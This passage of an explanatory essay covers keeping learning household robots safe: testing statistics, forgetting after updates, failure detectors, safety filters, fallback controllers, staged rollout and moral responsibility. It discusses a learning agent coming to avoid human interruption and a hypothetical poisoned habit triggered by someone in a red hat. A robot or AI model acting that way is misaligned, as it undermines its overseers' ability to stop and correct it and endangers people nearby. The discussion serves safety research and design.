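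A policy can also fit its old surroundings perfectly and still fail in new ones, a problem called distribution shift. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in vision-language-action models, reports that such models succeed on 80% to 90% of the tasks they trained on, but on 30% to 60% of unfamiliar tasks without further training.

Learning can itself cause distribution shift. A policy's failure rate is an average over the situations it meets:

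failure rate = Σ d(s) × f(s)

Here d(s) is the fraction of time the robot spends in situation s, and f(s) is the chance that its policy fails there. Learning changes f, as the engineers intended, but it often changes d too. Once the cup robot learns to take the route past the play area, it meets toddlers who never appeared in the back corridor. People also adjust to the robot. If it stops breaking glasses, the family may start leaving their best crystal on the table.

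Many robots combine several learned parts, which can each pass their own tests and still interfere with each other. Suppose one module has learned to grip glasses and another to back away from people. A child walks up just as the fingers close, and the second module moves the robot backwards, pulling the glass off the table. Both modules behaved as they had in testing. If a robot has ten modules and the maker keeps two versions of each, there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody is likely to test them all.

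Updating one part can cause a similar clash. If a maker using the method from *RL Token* retrained only the large network, the small network that adjusts the large one's movements would receive movements unlike those it had learned from.

### What 3,000 successful tests prove

Suppose a maker tests a fixed policy in 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is

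(1 − p)^3000

For p = 0.1%, this probability is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make the record even less likely, so the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For other records with no failures, the upper limit at the same confidence is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

A failure rate of up to one in a thousand may be good enough for plates. But a robot that lifts 100 objects a day could still drop one every ten days, and 10,000 such robots could drop 1,000 objects a day. To support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, the maker would need about three million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, that would take a single robot more than five years. The tests in *Learning from Fleet Experience* used 120 attempts per policy, and even 120 successes could not rule out a failure rate of about 2.5%.

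The trials also have to resemble the work the robot will do. Three thousand trials in the maker's test kitchen support claims only about that kitchen. To support claims about customers' homes, the maker would have to run trials in a fair sample of those homes, including ones with narrow doors or dogs that get in the way.

All this evidence concerns the policy that the maker tested. Suppose the maker then releases an update and can show that it changes the robot's behaviour in only 2% of jobs. In the worst case, the robot fails in all of those jobs, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. The old tests still provide some assurance, but the limit is about twenty times higher. For a neural network, the maker may not know what proportion of jobs the update affects.

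Learning during use weakens the evidence further. If a robot changes its policy after every 100 jobs, no version lasts for 3,000 trials. Thirty versions might together complete 3,000 jobs without a failure, which would suggest that their average failure rate was below about 0.1%. Applying that figure to the thirty-first version requires assuming that the next change will be as harmless as the earlier ones.

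### What a robot forgets after an update

Some changes are far from harmless. When a network learns a new task, it may lose an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They taught a large pretrained model five one-armed tasks in sequence, using 500 recorded demonstrations for each, and scored how much of each task the robot could complete. Policies trained on only one task each averaged 86.9 points out of 100. After learning all five in turn, the model averaged 31.4. It scored 20 on the first task and 0 on the second, but 85 on the fifth, which it had just learned. On a series of two-armed tasks, the corresponding averages were 88.0 and 38.3.

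A maker who tested only the newest skill would have missed this collapse. The researchers found an effective remedy in experience replay, which mixes recordings of old tasks into the training for new ones. With replay, the average rose to 97.2 on both series, better than the policies that had specialised in one task. Keeping 2% of the old recordings prevented almost all the forgetting, provided the training used them often enough.

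Forgetting had looked like a smaller problem in earlier simulations. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained models keep old skills well, especially with a little replay. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, combined with updating only a small share of its parameters, also preserves old skills. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were too alike, and that the models may have seen some of them during their original training. Their real-robot experiment shows that simple updates can cause severe forgetting, but it did not test the reinforcement-learning recipe.

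Replay may also protect less than it seems to. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained a model with replay on four series of tasks in simulation. The model forgot almost nothing when tested under its training conditions. The researchers then retested it on the old tasks with changes to the lighting, camera angle, background, layout, wording of the instruction, sensor noise or the robot's starting position.

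Under these changed conditions, success on old tasks fell by an average of 40 to 48 percentage points on three of the series and by 16 on the fourth. These losses were in addition to the model's initial difficulty with the change. Success often fell to about zero after the model had learned one or two more tasks. The analysis suggests that the network still contained information about where things were, but in a form that a decoder fitted under the familiar conditions could no longer read.

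A maker could therefore repeat all its old tests after an update, get the same excellent scores, and release a robot that copes much less well with a new lamp than it did before. The study used one model in simulation, so real robots may not lose as much, but it still gives makers a reason to vary the conditions when they retest.

### Predicting a failure as it happens

Even if nobody can list a robot's failures in advance, it may be possible to recognise one early, and several recent studies try to do this while the robot works. A policy that no longer learns can need such monitoring too, partly because its behaviour may be somewhat random. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the best current policies behave more randomly than earlier ones. They learn several ways to do a task and choose among them by sampling, so a robot might grip the same glass by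 the stem one day and by the bowl the next without having learned anything in between.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, look for two warning signs: a run of camera images unlike those from earlier successes, and inconsistency among the movements the policy generates when it samples repeatedly from the same situation. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both signs exceed a threshold. It needs no recorded failures, only 10 to 50 successful attempts at the task.

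FIPER was tested on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. On average, its most accurate version caught 91% of failures and raised the alarm about 30% of the way through the time allowed. It also flagged 35% of successful attempts. At those rates, a robot that fails on five jobs in every 100 would set off about 38 alarms, fewer than five of them real, and a family would soon learn to ignore them.

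Stricter thresholds reduced the false alarms to 16% of successes but caught only 72% of failures. The researchers prove a limit on false alarms for these thresholds, assuming familiar conditions, but the proof doesn't cover the version that caught 91%. They have no matching limit on missed failures, because that would require data about failures. The false-alarm limit also assumes that the successful attempts came from the policy the robot is now running, so the maker would have to collect new ones after an update.

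*SAFE* trains a failure detector on the internal signals of large robot models, using both successful and failed attempts. The detector's score reflects how often it rates a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one, with 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect ranking. Its best version on unfamiliar simulated tasks scored 78, compared with about 81 on familiar ones. This small drop is encouraging because a household robot will keep meeting new tasks.

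*ActProbe* (2026) predicts failures using only the movement commands that the policy sends to the motors. It reports a 9% lead over other detectors in detecting failures early in unfamiliar tasks, often before a person watching could see that anything was wrong. These systems predict only whether the task will fail, so they may not warn of a robot that will hurt someone while completing its task.

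### Predictable enough

People, dogs and large computer programs whose code never changes are also unpredictable in detail. Nobody can predict exactly where a dog will run in a park, but its owner may know that it doesn't bite.

Alaieri and Vellino argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that people can trust autonomous robots only if the robots apply known ethical principles in a deterministic and predictable way. A robot that learns from experience may not meet this standard, because people may be unable to predict its choices or explain them afterwards. The paper gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose developers found it hard to explain its mistakes and its brilliant moves against the champion Lee Sedol.

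But AlphaGo was unpredictable only within the rules of Go. Its developers couldn't foresee its next move, yet they could be confident that it would place one stone on an empty point of the board, whatever its networks had learned. Alaieri and Vellino's other example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, had no such firm limits. It adapted to what people on Twitter wrote to it, and some of them soon got it to produce racist and sexist remarks.

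A limit on behaviour may likewise be enough for a kitchen robot. If its motors are too weak to hurt anybody, the family needn't predict every movement of its arm. This assumes, for example, that nobody has fitted stronger motors and that the gripper isn't holding a knife. But an engineer can check these assumptions more easily than the behaviour of a network with millions of weights, and they stay true when the policy changes. Building such limits and testing updates before release are problems of control.

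The comparison with dogs offers limited reassurance, because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what a dog can learn in a week, but have no comparable experience of learning robots. Marino and Tamburrini expect robots that combine learning with planning and reasoning to interact with people in ways that no animal does. Unlike training a dog, a fleet update can also give thousands of robots the same bad habit overnight.

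Limits work best when harm depends on something simple, such as force or speed. Suppose the family's robot also hands an elderly relative her pills. It can stay well within every physical limit and still give her the wrong ones. To know she is safe, somebody has to predict which pills it will choose.

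## How people can keep control while a robot learns

Before a robot starts learning, people can restrict what it may learn. While it practises, they can override dangerous actions. They can also test a new policy before the robot uses it, and restore the old one if the new one turns out badly. Each of these measures depends on assumptions that sometimes fail.

Engineers proposed some of these measures before ETHICBOTS had finished its work. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON). The roadmap lists unpredictable behaviour from machine learning among the problems of household robots. In its section on humanoids, it recommends that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. It also calls for a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and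 for hardware and software keys against misuse. Santoro and colleagues' call for research on harmful errors followed two years later.

Taken literally, the Roadmap's rule about autonomy would always apply to every learning robot, since nobody can fully guarantee how one will behave. In practice, operators have to decide how much freedom to allow a robot for each job.

### Restrictions before learning begins

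The maker of the kitchen robot could let it learn where the mugs go without letting it change how it moves around people. This is easy if separate programs handle the two jobs. If one neural network handles both, training it on mugs may change how the robot moves near people. The maker then has to freeze part of the network, as Wang and colleagues did, or train only a small added network.

With an added network, the maker can also cap how far the robot departs from its tested movements. If the cap is 2 cm per movement, the robot can still drift, because fifty movements that each end 2 cm too far left may put its hand a metre off course. A cap on the total distance from the tested path would prevent this, but it would also stop the robot from learning a better path beyond that distance.

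People can also restrict where, when and with what the robot practises. It might explore only above the counter, with the kitchen door closed and plastic cups instead of glasses. But plastic cups are light and don't break, so they teach the robot little about handling thin-stemmed glasses. And if the family wanted a learning robot because one of them has a tremor, practice in an empty kitchen won't help much.

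Limits on speed and force work whatever the robot learns, provided they are set in a motor controller that training can't change. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so a moving mass of 4 kg carries 2 joules at 1 m/s but an eighth of a joule at 0.25 m/s. At the lower speed, the job may take up to four times as long. Low speed doesn't prevent crushing, because a robot strong enough to lift a 3 kg pan can press on a trapped finger with about 30 newtons, however slowly it moves.

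### A filter between the policy and the motors

A general speed limit slows the robot down even in an empty room. A filter can be more selective because it checks each of the policy's commands before it reaches the motors and replaces only the unsafe ones.

To build a filter, a designer writes a function h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. h(x) must be zero or positive in every state that counts as safe, and negative in all others. For example, h could be the distance from the gripper to the nearest person, minus a margin of 10 cm. When the gripper is 60 cm away, h is 50 cm.

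Checking that h is still positive isn't enough, since a fast arm may already be unable to stop in time. The filter therefore also limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −λh

With λ = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s when h is 0.5 m, at up to 0.2 m/s when h is 0.1 m, and not at all when h is zero. If the motors follow their commands exactly, h never becomes negative. Engineers call a function that can be used this way a control barrier function.

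When a command breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. If the policy's command is 0.6 m/s at a point where h is 0.1 m, the filter lowers it to 0.2 m/s, but it leaves a command of 0.15 m/s unchanged. Shielding, a similar technique for robots that choose from a list of actions, removes the unsafe ones from the list.

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tested such a filter on a robot arm and a Unitree H1 humanoid. Motors can't change a joint's speed instantly, so this filter chooses accelerations. To keep a joint's speed v below a limit v_max, for instance, it requires

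acceleration ≤ λ(v_max − v)

On the humanoid, the filter ran 400 times a second, ten times as often as the policy, and each calculation took about a third of a millisecond.

With the filter on, the researchers found no measurable loss of accuracy in the arm's ordinary reaching movements, using a tolerance of half a millimetre. They then changed the reference posture that the policy had used in training. The arm drove a joint past its limit and shut itself down when the filter was off, but stayed within the limit when it was on.

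The humanoid was a harder case. Its walking policy had already learned to respect limits on joint position and torque (the motors' turning force), but it still broke some limit about ten times a second on the real robot. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two versions of the filter. One stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would produce. The table gives the violations per second on the real humanoid.

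| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version reduced the total by 92%, but the acceleration version broke the speed limit slightly more often than the policy did alone. In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation. The filter predicts the effect of each command from a mathematical model of the robot, and the official model of this robot was wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The researchers could only partly correct it. If such errors disturb the acceleration by up to δ, the joint speed can exceed its limit by up to about δ/λ.

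The filter changed how the humanoid failed without making it walk worse. In a simulated test with fast walking commands, the median trial lasted 2.6 seconds without the filter and 3.1 seconds with the torque version. Every trial without the filter ended because the robot exceeded a joint limit or hit itself, while every trial with it ended in a fall. This protects the motors, but a fall might be more dangerous to a person standing nearby.

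On uneven ground, sometimes no command satisfied all the limits. The rate was about 5% with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. In these cases, the researchers either damped all movement or returned to the policy's own commands with capped torque. Neither fallback has the filter's guarantee, although the robot stayed up for about as long with either one.

These experiments used a fixed policy. Such a filter can also work with a policy that keeps changing, because the filter's calculation doesn't depend on how the policy chose the command. But the engineers must be careful about what the robot records. Suppose the policy commands a fast swing and the filter replaces it with a slow one. If the log pairs the fast swing with the harmless outcome of the slow one, training will make fast swings more likely, and the robot will depend more and more on the filter.

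Faulty perception is a greater danger in a home. The limits in Muraccioli and colleagues' experiments concerned the robot's own joints and body, which it can measure with internal sensors. To keep away from a toddler, the robot must first detect the toddler. If its cameras miss a small hand behind a saucepan and the nearest person they detect is two metres away, the filter will calculate a value of h well within the safe range and let the arm move at full speed. The arm can then injure the hand even if the mathematics is correct. A designer can make the robot slow down whenever something blocks its view, but in a family kitchen that would happen often.

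### A cautious controller in reserve

Sometimes adjusting one command isn't enough and a different controller has to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a standard arrangement, called Simplex, with a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Simplex was originally proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating systems safely while they run. A policy that is still learning fits well as the untrusted controller.

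*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses this principle to let a four-legged robot learn in the real world. It defines a set of safe states and, within that set, a smaller zone where the learning policy controls the robot. At the edge of the smaller zone, a second controller, based on a physical model, takes over and steers the robot back. The gap between the two boundaries allows for delays in computing, communication and the motors. Suppose the robot may tilt by up to 20 degrees and the switch happens at 14. If it is tipping at 30 degrees a second, the second controller has a fifth of a second to stop it.

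The robot also learns from the moments when the safe controller takes over. Near-falls are rare, so a learner that samples its experience at random would seldom practise on them. Mao and colleagues keep recordings of the takeovers in a separate store and draw more of the training examples from it as the robot gets closer to danger.

The safe controller depends on an accurate model of the machine and the ground. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier designs for assuming that a physics-based controller stays safe even when real conditions differ greatly from its model, and they designed theirs to adjust in real time. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) compares a similar teacher-and-student arrangement with other learning methods by counting falls. It reports that a rival method with built-in knowledge of physics still learned slowly and had safety problems, whereas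 the robot with a teacher adapted to its surroundings. Counting falls suits a robot walking outdoors, but it would miss most of what can go wrong when a robot works at a sink.

A reserve controller can itself be a learned policy, if it is cautious enough. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a clumsy but careful policy from a simulator or old recordings. The designer assigns a cost to each unwanted event and sets a budget d for the total. Leaving out a factor that gives later costs less weight, the robot may follow its new policy as long as

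cost so far + pessimistic forecast of future cost < d

The forecast assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then hands over to the careful policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 4. If the forecast is 5, the robot can go ahead, but if the forecast is 7, the careful policy takes over. The method raises the forecast wherever the robot's model of the world is uncertain. As the robot collects data, the uncertainty shrinks and the robot can safely try more.

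Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot stays within its budget throughout learning, and they report supporting results from simulations and real hardware. The proof requires that the careful policy is safe and that the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is sound. Because the budget limits the expected, or average, cost, a robot can stay within it and still occasionally cause a terrible event, unless the designer has assigned such events a high enough cost.

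Many fallback systems rely on a state in which the robot can safely wait. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares, in simulation, two ways of deciding whether a small car may carry out an action. One uses a learned function to judge whether the current state is safe, but that function may be wrong. The other simulates what would follow and allows the action only if the car can still reach a safe state, such as standing still. For these tasks, only the second method gives a provably valid filter.

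Standing still is safe for a car in a walled test area but less safe on a railway crossing. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a robot helping an old man out of bed may have no safe way to stop until he is sitting down.

### When a person presses stop

A human supervisor can notice dangers that the designers never thought of, but only with enough time and attention. UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) applies the principle that "ought implies can". It would be wrong to make drivers responsible for taking back control of a self-driving car if they can't understand the situation in time. The same applies to a captain who monitors several ships from an office on land.

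The UK-RAS Network also discusses the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 Max in Indonesia. The pilots repeatedly overrode an automatic system that was acting on the plane's controls, but they lost the aircraft. The previous day's crew had managed the same problem. That system did not learn from experience. When a robot does, its supervisor has the added difficulty that what they learned from taking over last month may no longer apply.

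Stopping a learning robot can also change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner never wanted that and the reward was correct.

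Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. The cup robot's rule moved its estimate Q towards the reward it had just received. When a task has several steps, the robot must also count what it can earn later. Two standard methods do this differently:

Q-learning: move Q towards r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: move Q towards r + γ × (value of the next action the robot actually takes)

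Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own actions. In the warehouse, an interrupted robot would follow a built-in "shut down" policy as if it had chosen to do so. Sarsa includes the value of that forced action in its estimate, which lowers the estimated value of going outside. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, which is still carrying the box, so the robot keeps going outside whenever nobody stops it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense under certain conditions, and that a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible too.

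One condition of the proof is that the robot can sometimes ignore the stop button while it learns, with a probability that falls towards zero. If it always stopped in a certain situation, it might never find out what would have happened otherwise. Under one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the robot could still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. A maker can install a switch that always cuts the power, but then the proof no longer covers what the robot learns.

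The theorem for Q-learning also assumes that the robot faces a finite number of situations, can return to all of them, and tries every action in each one infinitely many times. A kitchen robot that breaks a vase can't return to the situation in which the vase was whole. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible, including those that search directly for a better policy.

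Deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because it is likely to introduce its own bias. If nursery staff stop the cup robot whenever it gets too close to a child, deleting those trips leaves only the ones that went well, so the route past the play area looks better than it is.

If staff stop a robot because it did something it should never do, it ought to learn from being stopped. If they stop it because someone has just mopped the floor, it should learn nothing, since the route will be fine again in ten minutes. The recordings of the two interruptions may look the same, so the robot may need a second button, or a question afterwards, to tell "never do that" from "not now". Scheduled stops are different. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that somebody switches off every night at two. It shouldn't resist, but it should learn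 to finish what it is doing before then, and preferably to put down any glass it is carrying.

### Bad habits

The people who live with a robot can teach it badly without meaning to. A father in a hurry may press "good" whenever the robot finishes quickly, and so reward it for swinging its arm past the children. A grandmother may keep pulling its hand away from the top shelf because her favourite cup is there, and the robot may learn to avoid the whole shelf. Amin and colleagues assumed that their experts' corrections were good, but a maker can't assume that about every correction from a family, especially if two people in the house want the plates stacked differently.

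People can also teach a robot badly on purpose. EURON warned in 2006 about ill-intentioned people who could change a robot's behaviour "in dangerous and fraudulent ways". The keys it proposed would stop a stranger from teaching the robot, but not a bored teenager who is allowed to use it, or a burglar who has stolen the owner's phone. A clever attacker would teach a habit that ordinary tests don't reveal. For example, the robot might behave normally until somebody in a red hat asks it to open the back door.

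When a fleet shares one policy, a single home may supply only a tiny part of the data, so bad lessons from that home usually have little effect. This protection is weakest in rare situations. If only one household in 10,000 has a stairlift, that household may supply all the fleet's examples of how to behave around one.

The UK-RAS Network asks whether the owner of a self-driving car should be able to reject what the car learns from other cars, or to set a "risk appetite" as people do when they choose an investment. It doesn't answer the question. That choice would protect owners from bad lessons from other cars, but they would also miss the good ones, and the maker would have to test many versions.

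A maker can treat each new lesson as provisional. The robot could practise a new grip on plastic cups before using it on glass, and ask a second adult to approve any lesson that affects how it moves around people. Teaching should not be able to change the limits in the motor controller. If the robot saves each lesson along with who gave it and when, engineers can find a bad one. To undo it, they have to go back to a version of the network from before the lesson and retrain it without that recording, because deleting the recording doesn't remove its effect from the network.

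### Testing an update

Suppose the maker has trained a new policy for the kitchen robot. In the long run, it would raise task success from 90% to 95%, but also collisions from 1 to 4 per 1,000 runs. The maker knows the old policy's rates from long experience but has to test the new policy to learn its rates.

In a test of 300 runs, the new policy should succeed about 285 times, compared with 270 for the old one. The improvement will probably be obvious. The increase in collisions may not be, since the chance of seeing none at all is

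(1 − 0.004)^300 ≈ 30%

So almost one time in three, the engineers would see more clean plates and no collisions, and release a policy that hits things four times as often.

A longer test helps, but the rule for passing it matters too. The table compares three rules, assuming the test runs are independent and resemble the robot's real work.

| Rule for releasing the update | Chance that a policy with 1 collision per 1,000 runs passes | Chance that a policy with 4 per 1,000 passes |
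|---|---:|---:|
| No collisions in 300 runs | 74% | 30% |
| No collisions in 750 runs | 47% | 5% |
| At most 6 collisions in 3,000 runs | 97% | 5% |

Requiring 750 runs without a collision would stop most bad updates, but it would also reject more than half of the updates that are as safe as the old policy. A much longer test that allows a few collisions works better. At one run a minute, ten robots can complete 3,000 runs in five hours, though someone also has to spend time refilling the dishwasher.

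The maker also has to decide how to weigh success against collisions. For every 1,000 runs, the new policy produces 50 more successes and 3 more collisions. If the engineers use a single score that adds one point for a success and subtracts ten for a collision, the update gains 20 points and passes. If they subtract twenty, it loses 10 points and fails. A single score may hide the decision about how many extra collisions are acceptable in a penalty that someone chose hastily. A separate limit on collisions makes that decision visible, and a further limit on collisions with people would be better still, because hitting a child is worse than hitting a cupboard.

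Even a good test covers only what the engineers thought to include. To check whether the robot has forgotten old tasks, they need to repeat those tasks with varied lighting and layouts. They should also test the whole robot with its filter and fallback controller in place. If a new policy triggers the filter much more often than the previous one, they should look into it even if the robot never hits anything.

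Robots that learn in use change their behavior without waiting for a test. The maker could require them to keep working with the old policy while a copy learns in the background. The copy would take over only after passing a fixed set of tests in simulation, perhaps overnight. This would slow learning, and the tests are only as good as the simulation, but a person or an automated check could reject a change before the robot uses it.

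### Release, records and rollback

Customers' homes will contain things that the maker's test kitchen didn't, so even a carefully tested update may fail there. A staged release limits the damage by sending the update to a few robots first.

Say the maker has 10,000 robots that each do 20 jobs a day. If all of them receive the worse policy at once, they will cause about 800 collisions on the first day, compared with 200 under the old one. If only 100 robots receive it, they will cause about 8 collisions instead of 2. The maker could withdraw the update if those 100 robots have six or more collisions in a day. Under this rule, the maker would withdraw the worse policy on the first day about 81% of the time, and would wrongly withdraw a policy as safe as the old one less than 2% of the time.

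This assumes that the maker hears about every collision. A robot may not detect a light bump, and a family may not report one. If the maker hears about only half the collisions, the chance of catching the bad policy on the first day drops from 81% to about 21%, unless the maker knows about the missing reports and lowers the threshold. The first 100 homes must also resemble the rest, but volunteers for early updates may be enthusiasts with tidy kitchens and no small children.

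To find out why a collision happened, engineers need records, whether or not the law requires them. EURON proposed a black box to "register and document" what a robot does. For a learning robot, engineers need more than a video of the accident. They also need to know which policy was running, what was in the robot's memory, what command the policy gave, and whether the filter changed it. If the policy picks its movements partly at random, they may be unable to reproduce the error without the random numbers.

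If the maker sends out numbered releases, the log only has to record the version number. But a robot that learns in use has to save its own versions. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 megabytes, so saving one version a day for a year requires about 73 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. The videos are a bigger worry because they show a family at home. EURON also recommended encrypting and password-protecting sensitive data that a robot collects.

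If an update proves harmful, the maker can roll it back, provided somebody kept the old version. Restoring only the old network may not restore the old behaviour, because the robot's memory may contain entries made under the new policy, and a small added network may no longer fit the large one beneath it. The maker has to restore all the parts that worked together. Engineers should also check recordings made under the bad policy before using them to train the next version.

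The old policy may no longer suit the household either. If the robot has been learning in use for a year, going back to the factory version, which the maker has tested, removes whatever bad habit caused the accident. But that also removes everything useful it learned about the family, so the robot would start breaking the thin-stemmed glasses again.

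## Who is morally responsible for what a learning robot does

A woman owns a household robot that carries laundry and shopping around her flat and learns as it is used. Whenever it moves slowly along the hallway, she presses a button marked "too slow", and over a few weeks it speeds up. One afternoon it comes round the corner with a basket of washing and knocks over a neighbour, who breaks her wrist. The logs show that before the owner's corrections, the robot would have taken that corner at half the speed.

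Whether the owner is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) distinguishes three meanings. People are causally responsible for an event if they contributed to it, as the owner did by pressing the button. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as a teacher's duty to keep pupils safe. People are morally responsible for a bad outcome if it would be fair to blame or punish them for it. If a fly gets in a scientist's eye and she stumbles and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues, she is causally but not morally responsible for their deaths. Philosophers mostly disagree about whether the same is true of the makers and owners of learning robots when the robots cause harm.

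### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. We usually hold the operator responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it has a flaw. Matthias explains that the manual transfers control to operators by telling them what the machine will do in normal use, so they can decide how to act. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual. People who burn down their house with a normal candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

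No manual can list everything that a machine will do after it has learned from its surroundings. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog that Sony introduced in 1999. The imagined robot can change the way it walks, and it learns that galloping saves its battery. It then gallops into a small child. Matthias asks why the manufacturer, or the parents who switched the robot on, should be responsible.

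His argument has five steps:

1. A learning machine changes its behaviour while it works, so its makers and users can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
2. Because they can't predict this, they don't have enough control over the machine.
3. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they have control over it.
4. Nobody else has enough control over the machine either.
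5. For some of the harm that learning machines do, it would therefore be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

Step 3 is the control requirement, and Matthias takes control to include knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely, and having suitable alternatives. By his argument, neither the owner nor the maker of the laundry robot is responsible for the injury to the neighbour's wrist.

Matthias doesn't welcome this conclusion. He thinks people won't give up learning machines, so society must deal with the gap "in moral practice and legislation", but he doesn't say how. He mentions insurance only in a footnote, where he lists it with taxation as an existing way to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. His example is a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Insurance could pay for the neighbour's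 treatment, but by itself it wouldn't make anybody responsible for her injury.

### How programmers lose control

Matthias supports the second step with a history of programming in which the programmer gradually turns from a "coder" into a "creator" of software organisms.

A coder writes every instruction and can explain what each one does, so any error is the coder's own. An expert system draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. Its programmer may not know in what order it will use them, but can still read them and correct any that are false. A neural network has no such list of facts and rules to read or correct. If it keeps learning while in use, its programmer also has to allow errors, because the machine learns from them. In genetic programming, programs vary and compete, and the successful ones are combined into new programs that nobody wrote. Finally, a mobile robot may act where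 its programmer can't see it or step in.

According to Matthias, the control that programmers give up passes partly to the machine's surroundings, including its users. In the hallway, the owner gained some of that control when she used the button.

Parts of this account look weaker now than in 2004. Matthias claimed that useful machines would have to learn during operation, which would end the separation between training and use. But Amin and colleagues' espresso robots did useful work with policies that engineers had retrained between rounds of practice. Someone at a robot company therefore chooses whether its product learns in use. Matthias also argued that we can't do without learning machines, because jobs such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis are too complex for fixed programs. That argument only weakly justifies a learning robot that carries laundry, since its maker could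 sell it with a fixed policy or not sell it at all.

Control also comes in degrees. The maker can't choose every movement of a robot that learns in use, but it can set a top speed in the motor controller. Letting a button raise the robot's speed near blind corners is also the maker's decision. Matthias shows how programmers lose control over particular actions, but they can still limit the range of actions. A suitable limit might have prevented the injury to the neighbour's wrist.

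### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The owner couldn't have predicted that the robot would hit this neighbour on that afternoon, but people are often responsible for accidents they couldn't predict in detail. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car at that moment, but few people would excuse him, because he knew about the risk when he decided to drive.

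Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that the control requirement is false if it means control at the time of the accident. They hold that people are responsible if they helped cause the harm, decided for themselves, and knew or should have known what might happen. People can foresee that a self-driving car might hit a cyclist, even if the car's particular decision surprises them. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that whoever activates an autonomous system can foresee that it may make errors, and may therefore deserve blame for the results.

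Matthias considers whether statistical predictions would help, and rejects the idea. Even if we know that 97% of elevators work within 1% of their best performance, he says, this doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator will make no errors. That is true, but such figures can still matter morally. Suppose that a sped-up laundry robot makes 20 trips a day and knocks somebody over once in every 20,000 trips on average. The chance that it causes at least one such accident in a year is

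1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^7,300 ≈ 31%

An owner might never work this out, but a company with 10,000 of these robots should expect about 3,650 accidents a year. Its managers can be practically certain that many people will be hurt, even though they don't know who. If they approved the robot knowing these figures, they can't excuse themselves by saying that the neighbour's accident was unpredictable.

If the robots learn in use, the maker may not know their accident rate. But somebody decided to sell a machine whose accident rate could change in unknown ways, and we can ask whether that decision was reasonable.

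Foreseeing a kind of harm shouldn't be enough to make someone blameworthy for it. A company that makes kitchen knives knows that some customers will cut themselves, and a parent who gives a child a bicycle knows that the child may fall off. We don't usually blame them, because the risk is reasonable and they have taken ordinary care. In the epilepsy example, blame also depends on how large the risk was. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had told him he could drive, many people would call the crash a misfortune. Lauwaert and Oimann say that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it, but blame seems fair only if they shouldn't have taken the risk or should have done more to reduce it.

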